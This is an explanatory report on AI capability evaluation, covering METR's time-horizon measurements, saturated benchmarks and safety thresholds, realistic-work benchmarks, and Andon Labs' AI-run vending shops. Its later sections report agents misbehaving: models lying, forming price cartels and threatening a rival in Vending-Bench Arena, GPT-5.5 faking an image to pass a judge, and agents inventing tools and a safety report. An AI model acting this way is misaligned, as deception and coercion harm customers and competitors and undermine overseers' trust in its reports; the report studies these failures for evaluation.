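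The human times are also imprecise. According to the note, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the models that pass them look better than they are. To adjust for this, the researcher added more random error to the times, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times without error. The resulting reduction in the horizon is very uncertain and could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

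Every figure in the table lies inside METR's original interval for Opus 4.6, so all of them are consistent with the published estimate. The researcher thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these adjustments.

Later work by outsiders also found errors in the other direction. METR's times leave out people who tried a task and failed, which the March note listed as something it had not modelled. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, horizons rose by 28–47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

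The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

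The speed of progress seems to be a more reliable result than the horizon of any single model, which could easily be off by a factor of two. This is acceptable for forecasting AI progress, but it helps much less in deciding whether a particular model is below a danger threshold, because the decision depends on that model's horizon.

### The November 2026 update

METR introduced its longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

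*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. If a working week means 40 hours, the new figure exceeds the longest task in the old suite, so METR could not have measured it without new tasks. But this second-hand report gives the headline number without its interval, and the headline number for Opus 4.6 gave little idea of how uncertain that estimate was.

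Models still failed some of the new tasks. METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these again leave some room for models to improve, but they test a different kind of work from the one the time horizon was built to measure.

### What longer tasks cost

At least a year passed between METR's start on longer tasks and the November update, partly because human baselines are expensive. According to Lee, METR pays at least $50 an hour, so the 3,200 hours that Chan estimated for 50 new tasks would cost at least $160,000. Chan expected the total to exceed a million dollars, which implies a much higher hourly rate or many extra hours. Both are plausible, since METR needs scarce specialists and can use only their successful attempts to set a task's length.

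Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, because many of them would have to leave their jobs. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. He estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which is small by the standards of the AI industry. The work also takes time, during which models keep improving. Even once a new suite is ready, METR says that each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review runs for cheating.

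Evaluators can save time by estimating task lengths instead of measuring them, as METR had already done for many of its longest tasks. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the older suite. The share with measured times fell as METR added more long tasks, which matter most for an upper bound.

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, has models rebuild programs. Its main developer, Tom Adamczewski, told Epoch AI's podcast that he wanted a type of task he could make harder without redesigning it. The smallest programs are simple command-line utilities, and in principle the largest could have tens of millions of lines of code, like the Linux kernel. The programs he had prepared went up to around a hundred thousand lines and included Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024.

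Models still solved many of the early tasks before release. Adamczewski had help from collaborators but was the main person on the project with a lot of engineering experience, and he thinks three full-time engineers would have made the work much faster. The human times for MirrorCode are guesses, so a pass on a large program doesn't translate into a time horizon. Chan wrote on a forum that the tasks were less representative of METR's existing suite than hoped. MirrorCode specifies its tasks so precisely that a model can keep checking its work against the original program until the two match. That makes it a good test of whether models can build large software to an exact specification, but weak evidence about research, where nobody has a finished answer to compare with.

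### Safety decisions without an upper bound

Chan is mainly concerned about safety decisions. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it falls below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their policies. A low score on a hard enough test is good evidence for that, but a test the model passes can't rule out dangerous capabilities. Chan thinks that, at the current rate of progress, probably no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to do so for frontier models by mid-2027.

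His example is the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used evaluations to rule out ASL-4, a higher tier of its safety policy, for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

The survey has some value because the researchers know the work better than any outsider. But they work for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't rerun their judgement as they could a test. Staff impressions can also be very inaccurate. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data, it found informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If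 staff tend to overrate their models, their "no" on Opus 4.6 is more convincing, but nobody has shown that this bias affected the survey.

Chan considers other replacements for benchmarks and finds problems with each. Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI, take months. METR's study of software developers also became unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Forecasters may know too little about the latest models.

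He also suggests giving outside auditors privileged access to a company's internal information. METR has since tried this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most useful. Such access can give the evaluator much better evidence than a saturated test, but the public still has to trust the evaluator's conclusions.

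Chan's last point is that upper bounds are reassuring only while models are below the thresholds, and eventually an accurate measurement will stop being reassuring. This may already have happened. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has declared that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Once a company concedes that a model has crossed a threshold, its case for release has to rest on safeguards, so it no longer needs an upper bound there. But OpenAI still needs evidence that the model is below Critical, a higher level in its policy.

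### Replies to Chan

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks this kind of pessimism goes too far. He is right that a benchmark saturated on release is still informative, but it only gives a lower bound on what models can do. MirrorCode's early results showed that models could rebuild fairly large programs, which many people would not have guessed. A regulator could use such a result to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody could use it to show that a model is safe to release, so Burnham's reply does little to weaken Chan's argument about upper bounds.

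Burnham's argument about cost is stronger. He suggests measuring benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue, which makes even expensive tests look affordable. Adamczewski adds that good tests become more valuable as models become more powerful, and that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would be in enormous demand. The delay would remain, though Adamczewski hopes that AI tools will shorten it. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that they already double the speed of his work.

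A different objection is that the time horizon exaggerates what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's chart would predict. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted. If Naam is right, a model whose horizon METR can't bound may still have clear limits in ordinary research work. But this evidence comes from the developers, so an outsider who wants to use it to set an upper bound has to rely on what they choose to release. Naam made little use of Anthropic data because the company had not published enough detail.

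Burnham advises looking for tasks that people want done and that models still fail after about half a day of elicitation. He believes there are plenty. METR found some for its November update, but its own staff had to judge whether an evaluation designed by a model was useful. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task, but if the remaining failures are mostly in work that experts have to judge, the next upper bounds will rest on fewer attempts and on those experts' opinions.

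## Why choose real-world work over harder exam questions?

Some evaluators still respond to saturation with harder exam questions, but it is getting difficult to find short questions that experts can answer and the best models can't. Even a very hard exam is only indirect evidence of whether AI can do useful work, which is what most people want to know. Tasks from real jobs help with both problems, although a realistic task can still be a poor test.

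### The old recipe for hard benchmarks

In May 2026, Epoch AI declared the usual way of building reasoning benchmarks obsolete. The tasks in these benchmarks used only text, experts could finish them in several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and experts did better than AI. Evaluators who drop any one of these constraints can still build tests that leave AI room to improve, but they have to spend more time or money.

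The easiest change is to add pictures to the text. Epoch AI did this with its furniture test, and it thinks one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week. Models reason less well about images and space than about text, so they have room to improve on these tests. That may not last, because their visual reasoning is improving rapidly.

Some longer tasks may still be hard for models, but they cost more. The first long tests filled a model's input with data and asked it to keep track of it all. On one of them, GraphWalks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%, and Epoch AI suspects that such tests are nearly solved. It is more hopeful about tests in which a model plays a card game such as Magic: The Gathering many times. People get better at a game by playing it repeatedly, and the patchy evidence so far suggests that models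 don't. Very large software projects, like the hardest programs in MirrorCode, may also remain difficult. For tasks this long, evaluators have to pay for long runs and, if they want a human baseline, for weeks of specialists' time.

Evaluators can test proofs, reports and designs if they accept answers that a program can't check, but then somebody has to judge the results. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded proofs by Google's AI the same way as the students' proofs. According to Greg Burnham on Epoch AI's podcast, two judges score each proof against a detailed rubric, and Google's entries were anonymous. He would like evaluators to also send AI work to story contests and academic conferences, where people already judge each other's work. The main drawback is inconvenience, because evaluators can't have an Olympiad panel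 grade a new model's work on the day of its release.

### Problems that no human has solved

Evaluators can also stop requiring that humans do better than AI, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved math problems that grew to 50 in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems that people have seriously tried to solve, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can't search all the possible grids, but it can check one almost instantly.

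Using a verifier to check solutions keeps grading easy and removes the limit set by human ability. The solutions are also valuable in themselves, so nobody has to argue about whether success on the test carries over to something useful. However, the need for a verifier excludes most of mathematics. The problems mainly ask for a concrete object or algorithm, and they lean towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially well suited to such problems.

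Failures are also harder to interpret than on an exam, where people have already answered every question. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the open problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It tests each model four times per problem, with a million tokens of output each time. A failure may mean that the model is too weak, the token limit is too low or the problem has no such solution. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores because it retires each problem once someone solves it.

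The set has also needed a lot of maintenance. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had solved a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Brian had tried several times to prove it without success, and he expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it judged it, in hindsight, not notable enough, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath* page. That may be the right decision, but it is awkward to make after an AI has succeeded. Epoch AI has also removed problems with unreliable verifiers, and in September it added a "human + AI" label because it could no longer separate human solutions from AI ones.

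*FrontierMath Erdős*, a related benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. In October, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which Epoch AI says solved many of the problems. The 3% score was a fair measure of what Astra could do for $300, but a poor guide to what AI would soon do with more effort.

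### Why scores can be too high or too low

Epoch AI's recipe is for finding tasks that models still fail. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to move towards real work, arguing that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do in practice.

Evaluators argue that exam scores overstate models' abilities mainly because of how the models are trained. AI developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes, so any benchmark task precise enough to grade automatically can also be used for training. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Keeping the test tasks secret gives limited protection if the training tasks closely resemble them. Optimising for the score can also make a model worse for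 its users. Always guessing improves a model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure. Real tasks are also less clearly defined than exam questions, since the person who asks for the work often hasn't decided exactly what they want.

Benchmark scores can understate a model's ability because benchmarks have many tasks and small budgets. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which its models built a C compiler, an amount too large to spend on each of hundreds of tasks. A capable model may also fail because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots) or a limit on how often it can use a service, and no one steps in to help in a test that large. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while a government that wants early warning needs to know the best a model can do under favourable conditions.

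Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding open-world evaluations, which are long, loosely specified real-world tasks. Evaluators run each task once or a few times and judge the results by closely reading what the model did. The group's first evaluation had an agent publish an iPhone app.

The argument about understatement is a good reason to run a few expensive trials with human help. The argument about training is a weaker reason to choose realistic tasks, since developers can also train on realistic tasks that a program can grade. Loose specifications and human judges protect against this. Real work often has them, but an exam could too.

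### What happens when people judge the same code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is good evidence that test scores can overstate the quality of AI-written code, because METR kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but did not rely on its software tests alone to judge the code. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects in the benchmark review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed those tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

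Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the software tests. About half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

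The baseline comes from 47 changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the published averages imply a gap of more than 15 points. The maintainers also ignored whether a change came with its own tests, which favoured the models. On the other hand, they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they reviewed old problems whose original fixes they might have recognised.

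Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards. They rejected others that had passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of these basic failures in its work.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now. METR also found that approval rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was smaller and not statistically significant when it counted only models that had been the best at their release.

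The tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark. METR checked for this in 27 problems where AI-written changes had failed the tests, and maintainers would have accepted a change for only one of them. OpenAI had examined the hardest problems, where such faults are probably more common. On the problems METR used, the tests were mostly too lenient.

### Three benchmarks of paid work

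GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents are meant to measure paid work outside programming. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared them in February 2026. The last row of the table gives more recent scores, not all of which are comparable with the earlier ones.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
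| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for 44 occupations | Freelancers' past projects | Experts wrote them for law, consulting and banking |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a professional's | An AI model applies an expert's rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Latest best score | 79.9%, on Mercor's leaderboard for the 220 public tasks | 21.25% | Law 76.7%, banking 86.9%, consulting 95.3% |

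OpenAI wanted *GDPval* to cover a wide range of the economy, so it chose occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). One task is to write a price quote from a spreadsheet, as an account manager at a medical equipment company would. Experts compare the model's document with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard does not use OpenAI's grading, so its 79.9% is weak evidence of progress since February.

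The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic tasks, because clients on the freelance platform Upwork paid for them. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on them. An AI model succeeds if judges find its result at least as good as the freelancer's.

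The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the index rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8% in July 2026. Some of the increase probably came from giving models more time and better tools. In the first evaluations, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But better models clearly mattered too. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3% with the same kind of harness, although Fable 5 had three times the budget in dollars because its tokens cost more. By autumn, Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240.

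The index's results also contradict an assumption behind METR's time horizon, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Models did not succeed less often on tasks that took people longer. They still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours.

The rise on APEX-Agents from 30% to between 77% and 95% greatly overstates how much models improved. The 30% figure, from February, counted only tasks in which a model met every criterion in the rubric, whereas Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet. Mercor has also cut the benchmark from 480 tasks to 240. On another benchmark of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model scores 77.4% by the averaging method but passes only 45.9% of tasks, and the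 lower figure will matter more to a client who needs a finished contract.

Mercor also sells AI developers more than 50,000 tasks written by the same network of experts. Kapoor and colleagues worry about this kind of situation, in which a developer can buy training material that resembles the test. The sales aren't evidence that the leading models trained on such tasks, or that what they learned is useless outside the benchmark.

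Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until it accepted about as much work from older models as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33% respectively. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating the software this requires. The AI judge put the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for rankings. AI judging is less of a problem for APEX-Agents, whose rubrics Brand and Burnham consider factual enough for an AI model to check.

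### GDPval and the economy

GDPval's name suggests that high scores should be followed by large effects on the economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that "extremely strange things" would happen to the economy once models did better than many people on these tasks. By February 2026, OpenAI's best model won or tied 74% of comparisons. But Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the results didn't seem to show up in productivity statistics, although OpenAI had presented the benchmark as something like an early indicator of automation.

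Burnham's explanation is that the tasks are self-contained. The model gets one prompt with the files it needs, may search the web, and produces a document. An employee usually has to find out what is wanted, get information from colleagues, keep track of several projects and revise the work after feedback. Lee, the journalist who described METR's saturation problem, adds that goals often change during a project and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. GDPval tests none of this, so a high score is evidence that a model can do a well-defined office task, which is only part of a job.

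Brand and Burnham compare this to software engineering, where AI can fix individual bugs and add small features. Programmers still have jobs, but they spend more time delegating and checking. Checking can take a lot of work. At a score of 74%, experts consider about one document in four worse than a professional's, so an employer has to read all four to find it.

Slow adoption could also explain the missing effects, since businesses need time to reorganise around a new tool. Productivity statistics alone can't separate this explanation from the limits of the benchmark. But if slow adoption were the whole explanation, firms that used AI heavily should already be able to hand over entire jobs, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that they can't. The best models fail nearly four in five freelance projects, even though these need much less context than an office job.

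Adamczewski thinks the problem goes beyond GDPval. He said that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, to have much larger economic effects than the world saw. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark. Burnham replied that AI has already attracted enormous investment and growing revenue, so the benchmarks correctly indicated that something important was happening, even if people misjudged its form and timing. Burnham's point is reasonable, but it concerns AI progress in general, and an employer deciding whether to replace a team needs a much more specific prediction.

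### Realistic tasks can still be poor tests

Realism helps with construct validity but doesn't guarantee it, partly because realistic benchmarks can be narrow. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a judge can see or hear, so it has a lot of design and video work and leaves out most remote work. Brand and Burnham note that neither it nor GDPval measures as much as its name implies.

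Realistic tasks can also be badly graded. SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports and fixes, but many of its tests turned out to be faulty. OpenAI explains that developers wrote the original descriptions and tests for each other, often during long discussions. These tests check for one particular fix and may reject other correct solutions. A question written for an exam can be less realistic but have a more reliable answer key.

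GDPval has a different problem with time. Over half of its tasks rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% ask for work written as of a date that has now passed. One task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write after the events have happened.

A set of realistic tasks may also be unrepresentative. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compares agent benchmarks with US labour statistics and finds that the amount of benchmarking in each sector does not match the sector's share of employment or capital. Mercor's experts used AI models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. Picking tasks because models fail them is sensible for an evaluator who needs room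 for scores to rise, but the resulting score no longer estimates how often a model would succeed at the job.

The same model can score very differently on two benchmarks of realistic legal work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 76.7% on the law tasks in APEX-Agents but 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys built, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because the average share of criteria met is never lower than the share of tasks completed in full. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. A law firm could reach very different conclusions about the model depending on which score it saw.

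### What short reasoning tests are still for

Epoch AI supports testing models on complete pieces of real work but also wants to keep reasoning benchmarks, because a failing score on a long task doesn't show why the model failed. In the earbuds project, for example, a model might misunderstand the client, plan the animations badly or be unable to operate the 3D software. If the model does well on separate reasoning tests, evaluators have some reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

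Even when the best models have saturated a reasoning test, it can help rule out weak reasoning as the cause of a failure, but only at the level of difficulty it covers. A model with a perfect score on school mathematics may still have failed a long project because of a harder reasoning step. Epoch AI therefore still wants new reasoning benchmarks that are difficult for models.

Epoch AI is less enthusiastic about trick questions. Some models have suggested walking when asked how to get a car to a nearby car wash. Epoch AI compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases and thinks they are getting harder to find. Models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, which tries to measure these mistakes systematically. Epoch AI also expects models to catch many of them during longer work. Trick questions can refute a claim that AI never makes silly mistakes, but they are weak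 evidence about whether it can do a job.

Burnham thinks short tests can also show how far reasoning ability generalises. Epoch AI has a benchmark of chess puzzles, which AI companies presumably make little effort to train models to solve. Burnham argues that if a model solves very hard mathematics problems because it reasons well in general, it should also be able to solve chess puzzles, but models have made only halting progress on this benchmark. He wants the test to stay fairly obscure because developers could train for it if it became well known, as he thinks they did to some extent with ARC-AGI.

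## What happened when one evaluator moved from a simulated shop to real ones?

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has moved further from simulated tests towards real work than most evaluators. It released a simulated vending machine in February 2025, and by April 2026 an AI model was managing the company's shop and two human employees. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, judge a model largely by how much money it makes. The models clearly improved over that period. But the real businesses' earnings also depended on who the customers were and how much people helped, so it is hard to tell how much of a profit or loss was due to the model.

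### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs began by testing models for dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic as an early customer. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Backlund said that one of these is gathering resources over long periods. The founders chose vending machines because the business is simple and even a badly managed machine gets some passing customers.

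Their first public benchmark, Vending-Bench, gave a model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee. The model had to find suppliers, order goods by email and set prices. Other AI models played the suppliers, and one also estimated how sensitive buyers were to each product's price. A simple formula calculated sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 actions.

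Backlund thought any adult could run the simulated shop, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and save its remaining money. The simulation had no way to close it, so the $2 daily fee continued, and the model reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime. Petersson recalled that the same model earned more than the human baseline on average. Andon Labs later ranked models by their worst run because such failures matter to anyone who wants to use an agent.

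On that ranking, xAI's Grok 4 came first, Claude Opus 4 second and the human third. But Grok 4 had the advantage of keeping its business open for longer, which had little to do with business skill. The test limited the number of actions, and Grok 4 often used one that skipped to the next day. The podcast's host estimated that it made four times as much money as the human over about five times as many days, so it would have made slightly less per day. Petersson agreed that profit per day might be the more interesting figure.

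### Inside Anthropic's office

The founders had planned from the start to try a real machine. They choose projects partly for fun, and they expected this one to be scientifically useful too. Anthropic, which wanted to see how the simulated results would carry over to the physical world, gave them space in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge with an iPad checkout for about a month in spring 2025. The founders later remembered the model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's report is probably right.

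Part of the business was still simulated. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and the model's email tool couldn't send real emails. But the customers were real, and the model, nicknamed Claudius, handled them badly. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

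Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It blamed many of the failures on missing tools and on the model's training as a helpful assistant, and expected better software and models to fix many of them.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Six models had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 per machine. None had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

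Some of the reported losses were much smaller than they look. During a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. By its own count, the agent had taken on about $493,000 of costs for $40 of revenue. After someone questioned the plan, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. In another case, customers impersonated an employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to approve every purchase, so nobody got one. These cases are good evidence of poor judgement, but the shops' accounts would have looked much worse without human approval, so they don't measure how well the agents would have done alone.

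The agents also made things up. GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and kept describing it in detail after Backlund said he didn't believe it existed. A smaller OpenAI model invented a safety inspection report, with a link to a document that didn't exist.

### The second phase at Anthropic

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes a test of whether newer models would do better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

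Better models were only one of the changes. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent designed branded clothing, and many of its products made a decent profit. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from the metal cubes. Because Anthropic made so many changes at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

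Adding an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Claudius was still easy to fool. It and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a vote on Cash's name, Claudius announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. Anthropic wrote that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support", including to handle deliveries, stock shelves and get them out of trouble with customers.

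### Was the vending machine really solved?

Petersson gave a more confident account in June 2026, in the Fortune article *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said the machine was doing so well six months after its installation that it had become "a bit boring". A year on, he didn't think humans could do much better.

The improvement was real, but six months after installation would be roughly autumn 2025. Andon Labs had reported in August that none of its machines made a meaningful profit, and Anthropic was still describing substantial human help in December. Another explanation for the boredom is that, as Anthropic noticed, its employees had grown tired of trying to trick Claudius, which removed one of the main causes of its losses.

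The machine was becoming routine in one office, but Anthropic wanted customers it didn't control, so it then let Wall Street Journal reporters try it. They talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters tested both the old set-up and the new one, so the result may partly reflect the weaknesses of the old one.

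Newer agents seem harder to fool. Before Petersson's talk, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an agent called Vendo, which rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery and refused to supply firearms. But it couldn't handle dozens of requests at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. A competent human buyer could presumably have avoided these mistakes.

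Petersson's comparison has no human baseline, because nobody has reported a human running the office machine under the same conditions. For the simulation, Andon Labs does have an estimate of good play, and models were well short of it. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview from spring 2026, Petersson said models were still "way worse" than a human in the simulation.

Both of his statements could be true. An office fridge has a limited number of customers, and the one at Anthropic stood beside another fridge with free drinks, so a brilliant manager might earn little more than an adequate one. The simulation may reward skill more. If that is the explanation, even a large difference in skill would barely change the office machine's profit, so that profit can't show whether a model has reached human ability.

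### Is money a score without a ceiling?

The estimate of good play comes from Vending-Bench 2, which replaced the original simulation. Backlund said the first version had not really saturated, but its harness no longer matched how people used AI agents and it was expensive to run. The new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, each model runs a business for a simulated year, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. The fixed length should prevent a model from gaining an advantage by making its business last longer, as Grok 4 did.

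Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI says even the top models earn only a small fraction of this. The $63,000 figure is a best guess, so it is weaker evidence than a measured human baseline. Petersson described it as what a decent human would earn and thought the theoretical maximum was higher.

He also argued that a money score "never saturates", because a model can always make more. A score in dollars can't bunch up near 100%, but it still has a ceiling, because simulated customers will buy only so much in a year, whoever sets the prices, and only so many people walk past a real fridge. The advantage of Vending-Bench 2 is that its ceiling seems far away, which could also be true of a hard test with a percentage score.

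The benchmark could still stagnate if the leading models all earned about the same. The score also depends on how well the setup draws out a model's abilities. Andon Labs gives every model the same simple harness to avoid favouring any of them, and accepts that this may not get the best out of each one.

A more serious problem is that a model can make more money, and so score higher, by behaving badly. In Vending-Bench Arena, four models run competing businesses. They share suppliers and can see each other's stock and email each other. Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.6 lied, exploited a desperate competitor and formed price cartels. Claude Mythos Preview turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer, dictated its prices and threatened to cut off its supply. These are conduct failures, in which a model does something it should not have done, whether or not it completes the task.

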